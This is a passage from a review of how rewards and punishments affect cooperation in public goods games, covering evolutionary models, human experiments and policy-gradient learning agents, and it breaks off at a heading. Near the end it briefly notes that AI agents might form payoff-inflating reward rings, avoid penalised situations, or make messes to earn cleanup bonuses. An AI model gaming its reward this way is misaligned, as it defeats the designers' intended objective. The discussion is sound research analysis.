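where γ is the cost of punishing once, *g* is the value of a gift and *K* is the average number of earlier encounters in which a player could have revealed itself. With γ = 1 and *g* = 3, *K* has to be above one third. Very rare failures still have a drawback, because the punishers' advantage becomes so small that they recover slowly after a shock. Hilbe and Sigmund report that occasional failures leave their own results essentially unchanged.

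### Reputation in larger groups

De Silva and Sigmund expect similar results in public goods games with more players, if contributors withhold contributions when they know that their group contains few or no punishers. But each player in a larger group has more records to remember, and it is not obvious which ones are worth remembering.

*Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation* (dos Santos and Wedekind, 2015) directly compares reputations for contributing, punishing and rewarding. In its simulations, populations of 500 played public goods games in random groups, with about five games per player in each generation. Everyone watched every game. In one version, players knew whether the others had contributed in their last game. In another, they knew whether the others had punished defectors. In a third, players could reward contributors instead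 of punishing defectors, and knew who had done so. A typical strategy was to contribute only if at least a certain number of the other members had a good reputation. Every run started with defectors who didn't punish and lasted 20,000 generations.

A reputation for generosity rarely led to cooperation, except in small groups where players seldom forgot. A reputation for rewarding often got cooperation started, but players who contributed without rewarding anyone soon spread, and cooperation became unstable. A reputation for punishing supported cooperation best. Cooperation still declined as groups grew, but much less than with a reputation for generosity, and it lasted even when players forgot more often.

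The reason is that one known punisher can be enough to change a player's decision. In one set of runs, a player who contributed 1 unit got 0.66 back, a net loss of 0.34, and each fine was 0.5. A player who knew of one punisher in the group was therefore 0.16 better off contributing than not contributing. Knowing that somebody else contributed didn't reduce the 0.34 loss.

This also explains why forgetting does less harm. If a player in a group of 12 forgets each of the other members' reputations with probability 0.3, it remembers all 11 only 2% of the time. But if three of those members are punishers, it remembers at least one punisher's reputation 97% of the time. Dos Santos and Wedekind show a run with this group size and rate of forgetting in which cooperation still emerged.

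Cooperation could collapse even when players can gain a reputation for punishing. When nearly everyone contributes, punishers who contribute unconditionally do as well as those who first check for other punishers, so the unconditional contributors can become common. Players then contribute even in groups without punishers, which allows non-punishers to spread, and then defectors, as in the two-player game among strangers.

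The result for large groups also depends on a favorable assumption. Dos Santos and Wedekind raise the multiplier in proportion to group size so that a player loses the same amount per unit contributed in every group. With 30 players, each unit contributed becomes almost 20 units. If the multiplier stayed at 2, a player in a group of 30 would lose 0.93 of each unit contributed, and a fine of 0.5 from one punisher would no longer be enough to deter defection.

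Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, also find in their model that peer punishment is harder to establish in larger groups, because players must be more likely to know one another's habits before it can emerge. They suggest that this may be why most large societies leave punishment to central institutions.

### An institution that switches from reward to punishment

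Chen and colleagues model such an institution. It has a fixed budget for each group in a public goods game and splits it between rewarding cooperators and punishing defectors. The cooperators in a group share the reward equally, and the defectors share the punishment equally. As in the earlier models, players copy those who earn more.

Their standard example has groups of five and a multiplier of 2. A player who contributes 1 unit gets 0.4 back, so a player gains 0.6 by defecting. Suppose the institution has 0.35 units per player, or 1.75 per group, and each unit it spends changes a player's payoff by one unit. If it spends the budget on rewards, a lone cooperator receives all 1.75, but five cooperators get only 0.35 each, too little to keep them cooperating. If it spends the budget on punishment, a lone defector loses 1.75, but five defectors lose only 0.35 each and keep defecting.

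The best policy is to spend the whole budget on reward until half of the population cooperates, and then to spend all of it on punishment. The switch is sudden because each unit of the budget should go wherever it does more to reduce the advantage of defecting, and below one half that is always reward. The switching point doesn't depend on the size of the budget or on the multiplier. It comes earlier if a unit spent on punishment has a larger effect than a unit spent on reward. Working through the example gives these results:

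| Policy | Result with 0.35 per player | Budget per player needed for full cooperation from any mixed start |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | About 57% cooperate | 0.60 |
| Punishment only | Everyone cooperates if more than about 43% do at the start; otherwise nobody does | 0.60 |
| Reward, then punishment | Everyone cooperates | 0.31 |

The switching policy thus needs about half the budget of either incentive alone. When a single defector appeared in a fully cooperative population of 10,000, restoring full cooperation cost between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much with reward as with punishment or the switching policy. This ratio grows with the size of the population. Under reward, the institution keeps paying thousands of cooperators while a few defectors remain.

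Chen and colleagues also placed the players on a grid, where each played with its four nearest neighbours and the institution's response depended only on the local share of cooperators. With a budget of 0.22 per player, reward produced small scattered clusters of cooperators but not full cooperation. The switching policy produced similar clusters at first, then switched to punishment wherever cooperators had become the local majority, and cooperation spread to the whole grid. Punishment alone also reached full cooperation in the run they show, but with a budget of 0.75.

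These results cover cooperation and the institution's spending, but not how well off the players are. If the players fund the budget through an equal tax, cooperation spreads exactly as before, because the tax doesn't change the differences between their payoffs. But each player is poorer by the amount of the tax.

In other models too, reward can help establish punishment, though it may not be the only way to do so. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, let players pay into a common fund for punishment. In large populations, this fund becomes established only if there is also a reward fund, which must also reward contributions to the punishment fund. The reward fund later disappears. In contrast, *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* finds that an institution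 doesn't need rewards if players are free to stay out of the game. Punishment then leads to full cooperation however few players cooperate at the start, and it costs considerably less than reward.

### When players can punish or reward anyone

In the models discussed so far, players punish only defectors and reward only cooperators. Chen and colleagues, dos Santos and Wedekind, and Hilbe and Sigmund all assume this. Some of the conclusions fail if players can choose their targets freely.

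The strongest evidence against punishment comes from *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011). Players in its model meet once, know nothing about each other, and can contribute, defect or stay out for a small fixed payoff. Without punishment, the population cycles as defectors displace cooperators, players who stay out displace defectors, and cooperators then displace the players who stay out. On average, 34% of players cooperate across 100,000 random choices of payoffs.

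Adding cooperators who punish defectors raises average cooperation to 87%, because it stops the cycle at the point where everyone cooperates. But when anyone can punish anyone, cooperation falls back to 34%. Players who stay out can now punish cooperators, which keeps cooperators from displacing them, and defectors can protect themselves from players who stay out in the same way. Punishment then helps whichever strategy is already common, and it lowers the average payoff without increasing cooperation. If players have to take part, cooperation is even rarer, and the most common strategy is to defect and punish cooperators.

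Among strangers, then, the benefit of punishment came from a rule about whom players could punish. Reputation can take the place of that rule. Hilbe and Traulsen let responders punish defectors, cooperators, both or neither, in a game between two players. When nobody knows anyone's habits, cooperation almost disappears. Many players are then willing to punish cooperators, which costs them nothing because there are hardly any cooperators to punish. In a large population, punishment of defectors takes hold once the probability of knowing a partner's habits exceeds

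γ / (γ + *g*)

which is 20% if punishing costs 1 and a gift is worth 4. Just above this threshold, a population of 80 spends about nine tenths of its time cooperating, at least when players reliably copy whoever earns more.

Reputation has this effect because it gives players a selfish reason to punish defectors rather than cooperators. Partners give to a player known for punishing defectors, to avoid a fine, but not to one known for punishing cooperators, who would fine them for giving. The result holds even if every punished player retaliates, so that the punisher loses as much as the player punished, although with a fine of 3 the threshold then rises to about 43%.

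Reputation may not be the only remedy. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) finds that punishment of defectors can evolve without reputation if players contribute to it through a second public goods game, even when antisocial punishment is possible. But *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) lets players coordinate their punishment and finds that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits how long the resulting institutions last. Pooling contributions or coordinating punishment therefore does not guarantee that the punishment will fall on defectors.

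Reward is open to the same abuse, since defectors can reward one another. Saptarshi Pal and Christian Hilbe study this in *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, where responders may reward cooperators, defectors, everyone or nobody. Rewarding cooperators becomes stable above the same level of knowledge as in the two-player reward game, γ/*g*. With a cost of 1 and a gift worth 4, this is 25%, only slightly more than punishment requires. Rewarding defectors is never stable when rewards cost the giver something and players meet at random. It can become common if players are nearly anonymous and tend to meet others who use the same strategy, or if rewarding also benefits the giver. The model doesn't include punishment, so its results don't contradict Hilbe and Sigmund's finding that punishers displace rewarders.

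In groups, the bigger threat to reward is again second-order free riding. In a game with four players, a multiplier of 2 and a contribution of 1, a player who contributes loses 0.5 overall. If each reward is worth 0.2, a player needs rewards from all three others to make contributing worthwhile. Anyone who stops rewarding therefore loses the others' contributions, provided the others know that the rewards have stopped. If each reward is worth 0.4, two rewarders are enough, and the third can stop rewarding without losing those contributions. More valuable rewards can therefore make it harder to keep everyone rewarding. If players often try new strategies, the population may settle into a stable mixture of contributors who reward and contributors who don't.

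Larger rewards can also make cooperation harder to start. *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* (dos Santos and Peña, 2017) studies reward funds that cooperators share only with cooperators and defectors only with defectors. Larger funds help cooperators keep a fund they already have, but prevent such cooperators from spreading when they are rare. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the cost difference, because that calculation assumed that somebody would reward the first few cooperators and nobody would reward the defectors.

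Chen and colleagues haven't tested the switching policy against antisocial incentives, which they leave out on the ground that these can only reduce cooperation. They did check that occasional errors by players or by the institution don't change their main results, but those checks don't cover an institution that defectors control or one that rewards its own supporters. Their savings therefore apply to an authority that can see who contributed and wants everyone to contribute. Players who sanction each other would need some other reason to choose the right targets, and in most of these models reputation provides it.

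## Experiments with people

Players in the evolutionary models copy whoever earns more, but people bring ideas of fairness to a game, think ahead, and sometimes pay to punish a stranger they will never meet again. Experiments test whether punishment is still more stable than reward, as predicted, when players do more than copy. Many of them also measure welfare.

### The average effect of each incentive

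Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 results from 76 papers, 154 on punishment and 33 on reward. Each result compares cooperation in a social dilemma with and without the incentive. To put them on one scale, they used a measure called *d*:

*d* = (average cooperation with the incentive − average cooperation without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much cooperation varies within each condition. If people contribute 10 units on average without punishment and the standard deviation is 5, a *d* of 0.7 means they contribute an average of 13.5 with punishment. If contributions also follow a bell curve, about 76% of people who face punishment contribute more than the average for people who don't, compared with 50% at a *d* of 0.

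The average effect was 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for reward. A gap of this size could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), so Balliet and colleagues call the effects statistically equivalent, but that doesn't show they are equal. There are so few results on reward that its average effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.70. The effect of punishment also varied so much between studies that it reduces cooperation in perhaps one setting in ten.

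| Setting | *d* for punishment | *d* for reward |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| One round only | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Several rounds | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Incentive costs the giver something | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Incentive is free to the giver | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Both incentives worked better over several rounds than in single rounds, and over several rounds they were almost equally effective. In single rounds, the effect of reward was small enough to be due to chance. In experiments with a standard design by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, the effect of punishment was 1.02 when groups stayed the same and 0.37 when the experimenter formed new groups after every round. No reward study in the sample used new groups for each round, so the meta-analysis can't separate the effect of familiar partners on reward from the effect of extra rounds.

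The larger effect of costly incentives is surprising, because a fine takes the same amount from a free rider no matter what the punisher pays. Balliet and colleagues suggest that people see a costly incentive as a sign that the giver cares about the group. But the evidence on costly rewards is thin, with only eight results, and two of the largest (2.17 and 1.88) come from a single paper.

The comparison between reward and punishment is also indirect, because the two usually came from different sources. After Balliet and colleagues merged results that shared participants, the experimenter had provided the reward in 19 of 26 cases, but participants had punished each other in 82 of 122. Most of the evidence on reward is therefore about something like a training bonus, not rewards between peers. The effect of reward was almost the same whether it came from the experimenter (0.50) or from peers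 (0.52). Peer punishment had a larger effect than punishment by the experimenter, but the difference was no longer significant once Balliet and colleagues took the cost of the incentive into account.

They also warn that *d* measures cooperation, not welfare.

### Fifty rounds with the same partners

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, compared the two incentives directly and measured earnings as well as contributions. They put 192 people into groups of four to play the public goods game from the worked example, with 20 units each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. The groups stayed together for 50 rounds, but the players didn't know how many rounds to expect. Each player kept the same ID number, so players could recognise one another while remaining anonymous.

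After each round, everyone saw what each player had contributed. In the control condition, the next round then began. In the other three conditions, each player first chose how to treat each of the other three players. In one condition they could punish or do nothing, in another they could reward or do nothing, and in the last they could punish, reward or do nothing. A punishment cost 4 units and took 12 from the target, and a reward cost 4 units and gave the target 12. Players saw how each of the others had treated them, but not how the others had treated one another.

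| Condition | Groups | Groups that reached full contribution | Highest possible payoff per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| Punishment | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| Reward | 11 | 8 | 56 |
| Both | 11 | 9 | 56 |

*Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* (Yong, 2009) reports that average contributions in the control groups fell from 14 units to 8. Contributions stayed high with punishment and rose in both conditions with reward. Rand and colleagues found the three incentive conditions equally effective at maintaining contributions, although ten or eleven groups per condition are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

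Earnings differed much more. Groups that could reward earned significantly more than groups that could only punish, and even the lowest-earning reward group earned more than the highest-earning punishment group.

#### Where the extra earnings came from

Each reward took 4 units from the giver and gave the recipient 12. If all four players reward each other in every round, each spends 12 units and receives 36, a gain of 24. Full contribution to the pool adds half as much, raising each player's payoff from 20 to 32. A group that contributes nothing to the pool but exchanges all these rewards can earn 44 per player, compared with 32 in a punishment group that cooperates perfectly and never has to punish.

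In every reward group, players used at least half of their opportunities to reward. These rewards alone added at least 12 units per player per round, so even a group that contributed nothing would have earned 32 units per player, the most that any punishment group could earn. The reward groups would therefore have earned at least as much as the punishment groups even if rewards had not increased contributions.

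Rand and colleagues also compared each group's earnings with the maximum possible in its condition, and found no significant difference between the three incentive conditions. This comparison is also inconclusive because the maximum differs between conditions, so a group that never contributes, rewards or punishes reaches 63% of the maximum in the punishment condition but only 36% in the reward condition.

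Suppose instead that a reward cost 4 units and gave the other player 4, so that rewards only moved money between players. If contributions stayed the same, reward groups would still avoid the 16 units that each punishment destroys, but this advantage would be small once punishment became rare, as it did in most punishment groups. Most of the earnings gap late in the game must therefore come from the money that rewards created.

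People might also stop rewarding if a reward were worth no more than it cost to give. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* describes an experiment by Vyrastekova and van Soest in which rewards increased cooperation only when they were worth more than they cost. In another, by Sefton and colleagues, rewards raised contributions only for a while. Players in both experiments didn't learn who had rewarded them, which gave them less reason to reward. Rand and colleagues combined known partners with rewards worth more than they cost, so we can't tell whether either alone would have been enough to keep people rewarding.

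#### Why people kept rewarding

As the game went on, players rewarded more often and punished less often. In the evolutionary models, rewarders lose out to players who accept rewards without giving any. In a fixed group, a player can stop rewarding such a partner. The partner then loses 12 units a round, as much as from a fine, while the player saves 4 units instead of spending them. Withholding a reward therefore punishes the partner without the cost that tempts players to leave punishment to others.

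People also used the two incentives differently. They punished players who contributed less than the group average, whatever that average was. In the reward condition, only players who contributed 16 to 20 units were more likely than not to receive a reward. Punishment therefore gave people a reason to contribute at least the group average, while reward gave them a reason to contribute nearly everything. Rand and colleagues note that this fits earlier experiments in which rewards encouraged the best behaviour but did little to discourage the worst.

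When both incentives were available, groups that were more likely to reward good contributors contributed more and earned more. Groups that were more likely to punish low contributors didn't contribute more, and groups that punished more earned less. These are correlations across about ten groups. Rand and colleagues checked that the benefit of rewarding wasn't simply due to some groups being more generous from the first round, but they didn't assign groups to reward more or less.

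Mutual rewards can also keep people contributing to a public good that is worth less than what they put in. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, participants had fixed identities and could reward each other. They contributed actively to such a good and rewarded each other even though they understood that it was inefficient. When participants could neither reward nor punish, stressing the inefficiency significantly reduced contributions. People seem to have contributed in order to be included in the exchange of rewards. In such cases, the rate of cooperation is a poor guide to whether the group benefits from the public good.

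### Contributions and welfare in 360 games

Rand and colleagues tested a single set of rules, and other rules might have produced different results. Alsobay and colleagues, a team that includes Rand, varied 14 features of the public goods game at once. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 people recruited online. Each version with punishment had an otherwise identical counterpart without it. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026).

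Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the stake but lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63. If nobody punishes or rewards, the welfare score equals the share of the stakes that players contribute, so contributions of 80% should give a score of about 0.80. The actual score was 0.17 lower. Players therefore gained about 0.07 from higher contributions and lost more than twice as much through fines and the cost of imposing them. This estimate is approximate because players in some versions could also reward each other.

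Punishment's effect on welfare varied widely. Alsobay and colleagues sorted their first 320 versions into 20 clusters of similar games. In one cluster, punishment raised welfare from 0.56 to 0.80, a gain of 43%. In another, it lowered welfare from 0.78 to 0.44, a loss of 44%. Most of these versions had been played only once, so the estimates were noisy, and the most extreme of many noisy estimates usually exaggerate the true effect. A second wave tested 20 new pairs of versions, with roughly ten groups playing each version. The largest gain was 29%, from 0.63 to 0.81, but the largest loss was again 44%, from 0.72 to 0.40. About a third of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between the games, and the rest was noise.

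Statistical models predicted these differences better than people did. Alsobay and colleagues fitted models to the first wave and used them to predict how groups with punishment would do in the second. The best model explained 53% of the variation. The average prediction of 53 experts explained 2%, and that of 500 laypeople explained 5%. None of the 553 people did better than the model.

#### What made punishment help or harm

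The most important feature was whether players could talk to each other in a chat window. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled this information, the model's error rose by 60%, more than three times as much as for any other feature. Punishment consistently did better with chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players may have used chat to agree on what everyone should contribute and whom to punish, but didn't test this.

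Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat. This is hard to reconcile with some earlier results. Balliet and colleagues calculate that the effect of punishment on contributions rose from 0.71 in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's 10-round games to 1.95 in their 50-round games. According to Yong, Gächter's group concluded that punishment leaves people better off in the long run. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, where players couldn't communicate, groups that could punish earned more than the control groups in the second half of the game.

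One possible reason for the disagreement is that Alsobay and colleagues' games lasted at most 30 rounds, which gives a group less time to recover the cost of early punishment. Another is that punishment had less free riding to eliminate, because their players already contributed 73% of their stakes without it, compared with 40% by the end in Rand and colleagues' control groups.

In some versions, players could see what the others had earned and which rewards and punishments they had received. This weakened the benefit of longer games with chat. Players may lose interest in enforcing cooperation when they see that free riders or non-punishers earn more, or they may find it easier to retaliate. Alsobay and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

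Punishment also did consistently better when players could reward each other, although this feature improved the predictions only slightly. Each coin spent on a reward gave the other player between 0.5 and 1.5 coins, compared with 3 units per unit spent in Rand and colleagues' earlier experiment. At 1 coin, the middle of that range, rewards create no money. The benefit therefore probably didn't come only from money creation, unless players mostly rewarded each other in the versions where rewards gave more than they cost.

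Even so, small profits can distort the results. In one game, 15 players used the chat to organise a ring in which they spent all their coins on rewarding each other every round, and they scored 27 on a scale where full cooperation scores 1. Alsobay and colleagues excluded this group as an outlier. A group of AI agents that looks for the highest total payoff could well find the same strategy.

The strength of punishment, or how much each coin spent took from the target, was the least useful feature for prediction. Balliet and colleagues also found little difference between studies in which each unit spent took away 1 unit (0.87) and those in which it took away 4 (0.90), though they had only a few results for each. In the evolutionary models, by contrast, a heavier fine makes it much easier for cooperation to start. People may respond to the disapproval as well as to the money they lose.

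Alsobay and colleagues also varied whether players learned who had punished or rewarded them. They don't list this among the important features, but we can't infer much from that about the value of reputation in general. Players always saw what the others had contributed, so the experiment had no comparison group without a record of contributions. Since people could take part only once, nobody carried a record from one group to another.

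Alsobay and colleagues measured the effect of adding punishment and did not compare it directly with reward. Their results still give a reason to doubt any general claim about whether punishment is worth its cost, including one based on the favourable result that Rand and colleagues found in a single version of the game.

### Reputation alongside punishment

Rockenbach and Milinski (2006), in *The efficient interaction of indirect reciprocity and costly punishment*, studied punishment among people who also have a reputation to protect. Some participants played a public goods game in which they could punish each other. Others could also decide, in separate rounds, whether to donate to a player whose earlier contributions they could see, so a free rider could lose donations as well as pay fines. Biologists call this kind of giving indirect reciprocity, because a person who helps others later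 receives help from someone else.

In groups with both punishment and reputation, people punished each other less often and the risk of punishment steadily fell, according to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases*. On the rare occasions when they did punish free riders, they were harsher than people in groups with punishment alone. The total cost of punishment fell by two thirds, and contributions were the highest of all the groups. Participants who could choose between groups increasingly joined the one with both punishment and reputation.

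Reputation thus narrowed the gap between contributions and welfare. People could discipline free riders more cheaply, because refusing to donate to a free rider saves the money that a fine would cost. This is similar to withholding rewards in Rand and colleagues' experiment, except that here a person's record reached people who had never dealt with that person.

The experiment doesn't show that information alone would have had this effect, because the donation rounds gave people both a record to consult and the chance to withhold donations. Participants also had some choice of group, which may have brought cooperative people together.

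This result also differs from the models in the kind of reputation that led to cooperation. In dos Santos and Wedekind's simulations, a reputation for contributing rarely led to cooperation, while a reputation for punishing often did. Rockenbach and Milinski's participants built their reputation by contributing and donating, and it worked well. They could withhold a donation from a free rider alone, whereas the simulated players could respond to a free rider's record only by contributing less to the common pool, which hurts everyone.

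### People who punish cooperators

In the experiments so far, most people punished free riders, but Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found that this isn't true everywhere. They ran the same game in 15 countries, with groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds, and compared contributions with and without punishment.

Balliet and colleagues calculate an effect of 2.14 for the Australian participants, 1.64 for the South Korean ones and 1.36 for the American ones. The effect was much smaller in Russia (0.39) and Turkey (0.33). In Ukraine, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Greece it was between 0.08 and −0.16, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

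A major reason was antisocial punishment. Balliet and Van Lange (2013) explain in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* that people in some societies punished players who had contributed more than they had. A person who expects a fine for contributing has less reason to contribute, and the group also pays for the fine. Rand and colleagues write that antisocial punishment is rare among participants from the United States and Britain but quite common in Greece and Oman. They warn that punishment could easily lower earnings in places where antisocial punishment is common, so their results from Boston may not apply there.

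This is roughly what Rand and Nowak's evolutionary model predicts when players can punish anyone. But players in that model know nothing about each other, whereas Herrmann and colleagues' participants stayed in the same group. The participants may still have lacked information about the punishers. Rand and colleagues point out that in most punishment experiments, people learn how much they were punished but not by whom. Nobody can then gain a reputation for punishing free riders, and that reputation is what makes punishing them profitable in Hilbe and Traulsen's model.

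Identifying the punishers may not be enough to protect high contributors from punishment. Players in Rand and colleagues' experiment always knew who had punished them, but those who contributed more than the group average received more punishment than those who contributed exactly the average.

Balliet and Van Lange asked how societies where punishment works differ from others. They compared two predictions about trust, meaning how much people in a society generally expect good intentions from others. Punishment might matter most where trust is low, because people there expect others to contribute only under threat. Or it might work best where trust is high, because people there agree on what everyone should contribute to the group and expect others to help enforce it.

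"Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies: A Meta-Analysis" combined 83 studies with 7,361 participants, all using Fehr and Gächter's design. Punishment increased contributions more in societies with high trust. The analysis accounted for wealth, inequality, democracy and other differences, but 18 societies are few for separating so many possible causes. The result still shows that the same payoffs and rules for punishing can have opposite consequences depending on who plays.

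### From people to trained agents

Fines and rewards change a group's total payoff in the same way whether its members are people or AI agents, so the gap between contributions and welfare can appear among AI agents too.

People's responses to the incentives are a less reliable guide to how learning agents will respond, because people already tend to cooperate and to punish. In Rand and colleagues' control groups, players contributed an average of 14 of their 20 units at the start, before anyone could have learned that cooperation was profitable. People also punish in single rounds, where the punisher can't expect anything in return. A reinforcement learner that begins with random actions and receives only its own payoff has neither habit, and during training it has to discover a reason to contribute, punish or reward.

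People may respond more strongly to costly incentives because they see them as a sign of goodwill. If so, there is no reason to expect the same of an agent that learns only from its own payoff, because a 12-unit reward is the same to it whether the giver paid 4 units or nothing. Balliet and colleagues' comparison of free and costly incentives is therefore unlikely to apply to such an agent, unless it can see who pays and learns that this predicts something useful.

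People can also resent an incentive. Balliet and colleagues discuss evidence that fines can reduce trust, provoke retaliation and turn an ethical decision into a business decision. In two experiments by Tenbrunsel and Messick, people cooperated less when they faced a sanction, with effects of −0.43 and −0.67. A trained agent may also retaliate, but only if training has made retaliation more likely. Its designer might be able to prevent this by changing the rewards, but a person's anger can rarely be prevented that way. But agents with no sense of fairness may also lack any aversion to punishing cooperators.

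Another difference is that words can influence people without any incentive. Chat mattered more than anything else in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) found that a simple message appealing to people's goodwill was enough to produce high rates of cooperation over many rounds, even though nobody could punish free riders. Because the message didn't change the payoffs, it couldn't affect a simple learner that receives only numbers. A language model, however, can read the message and has learned from text in which people discuss fairness, blame and gratitude. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether language models behave like people in these games.

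In *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, Lefebvre and Stenger (2020) gave people temporary rewards or punishments, some monetary and some not. Monetary punishment produced the highest contributions while the incentives lasted. After the incentives ended, contributions didn't immediately return to the level without incentives, and the effects of rewards lasted considerably longer than those of punishments.

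They suggest that people who had received rewards returned the favour later. If so, the advantage depends on something like gratitude, which a reward in training doesn't produce by itself.

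## What a reward or a penalty does to a learning agent

The evolutionary models may be a better guide to learning agents than experiments with people are. Some simple learning rules change an agent's behaviour almost exactly as imitation changes a population, even though the agents don't copy one another.

### Learning as selection among actions

One such rule is Cross learning, which the economist John Cross proposed in 1973. The agent has a probability for each action and receives rewards between 0 and 1. After each action, it raises that action's probability by the reward times the gap between that probability and 1, and shrinks the other probabilities so that the total stays 1.

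Suppose an agent cooperates half the time, and cooperating earns 0.4 while defecting earns 0.6. If it cooperates, its probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If it defects, the probability falls to 0.2. The average of the two is 0.45, a drop of 0.05. The replicator equation gives the same change for a population in which half the members cooperate: 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.05.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, gave conditions under which a learner follows the replicator equation when its learning steps are very small. The probabilities of the agent's actions then change in the same way as the shares of strategies in an evolving population. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) shows that in a public goods game without incentives, a large population of Cross learners comes to defect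 with high probability, because defecting always earns more.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for actor–critic learning, which is closer to current practice. The agent has a critic, which estimates how much each action is worth, and an actor, which makes the better actions more likely. When the critic learns much faster than the actor, the policy follows the replicator equation plus a term for random exploration.

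### Where the match breaks down

The replicator equation describes average change, but a single agent learns from its own random sequence of actions. Suppose a Cross learner starts with two equally likely actions that both always earn 0.5. Its probabilities shouldn't change on average, yet after one action they are 75% and 25%, and eventually it takes the same action almost every time. This resembles neutral drift in a population. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) explains that the equations are exact only for infinite populations, and that in finite ones chance can eliminate a strategy that would survive under the equations.

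Larger learning steps can also change the outcome. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) studied games in which players choose between resources that get worse as more players use them. In these games the replicator equation always settles. With large steps, a rule based on imitation could settle, become unstable or turn chaotic, while a standard rule called exponential weights almost inevitably became chaotic.

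The replicator equation treats each situation separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes an agent less likely to defect against one partner may also change how it treats other partners or how it performs unrelated tasks.

Learning agents can also take later rewards into account. Geng and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 4 each per round and a lone defector earns 5. Any defection moves the game into a barren state, where both agents earn nothing and the game has a 5% chance of recovering each round. An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the current round, so it defects to earn 5 instead of 4. At a discount factor of 0.9, mutual cooperation is worth 40, while defecting once and then cooperating again is worth only about 16. Cooperation can therefore last without any bonus or penalty, although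 mutual defection is stable too.

The amount of exploration then affects which outcome the agents reach. With little exploration, only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation at this discount factor. With a moderate amount, all of them did, because exploration weakened strong preferences for defecting, which let the agents discover that cooperation earned them more reward. Too much exploration also weakened the preference for cooperating. Geng and colleagues note that random choices of single words or movements may not help with longer tasks, since they may disrupt a plan without producing a different one.

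The evolutionary results are therefore most likely to carry over to short-sighted agents that learn in small steps and have few situations to tell apart.

### Why a bonus and a penalty push equally hard

Unlike peer punishment or reward, a training bonus or penalty costs the other agents nothing, which makes the comparison much simpler.

A policy gradient is a training method that makes an action more likely in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out. Suppose an agent makes one choice and contributes to a public good with probability *p*. If contributing earns *R*<sub>C</sub> on average and keeping the stake earns *R*<sub>D</sub>, the agent's expected payoff is

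*p* × *R*<sub>C</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *R*<sub>D</sub>

A small increase in *p* changes this in proportion to *R*<sub>C</sub> − *R*<sub>D</sub>, so only the difference between the two payoffs matters. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a public goods game with five players, a stake of 1 and a multiplier of 3. A contributor gets back 3/5 = 0.6 of its stake, so the difference is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, whatever the other four do.

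A bonus of *b* for contributing changes the difference to

(*R*<sub>C</sub> + *b*) − *R*<sub>D</sub> = *b* − 0.4

and a penalty of *b* for keeping the stake changes it to

*R*<sub>C</sub> − (*R*<sub>D</sub> − *b*) = *b* − 0.4.

A reward and a penalty of the same size have an equal effect on the agent's tendency to contribute, and each has to exceed 0.4 to make contributing more likely. The table shows the case where two of the other four players contribute.

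| Incentive | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the stake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | +0.1 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | +0.1 |

The same calculation applies to fines from peers. If all four other players fine a free rider, each fine only has to exceed 0.1.

A neural network changes *p* indirectly, by adjusting the parameters that determine it. This multiplies the push by a factor that depends on *p* but not on the type of incentive. For the simplest policy of this kind, the factor makes learning very slow when *p* is near 0 or 1. An agent that contributes 1% of the time changes about 640 times more slowly than one that contributes half of the time, compared with about 25 times more slowly under the replicator equation. A bonus or penalty that a designer introduces after agents have settled into defection may therefore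 seem to do nothing for a long time.

### When the equivalence fails

Whatever the agent does, it receives *b* more per decision under the bonus than under the penalty. This constant difference often affects learning, but when it doesn't, the two incentives are equivalent.

#### Avoiding the situation

Suppose the agent in the table can also sit out the game and earn 2.0. Without an incentive, it joins, keeps its stake and earns 2.2. With the bonus, it joins, contributes and earns 2.3. With the penalty, it can earn at most 1.8 by joining, so it sits out and the group loses a contributor. Some simulated agents have likewise learned to avoid an object that brought penalties. By contrast, an agent that earns a bonus for every mess it cleans up has a reason to look for messes or make them.

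#### Ending the episode early

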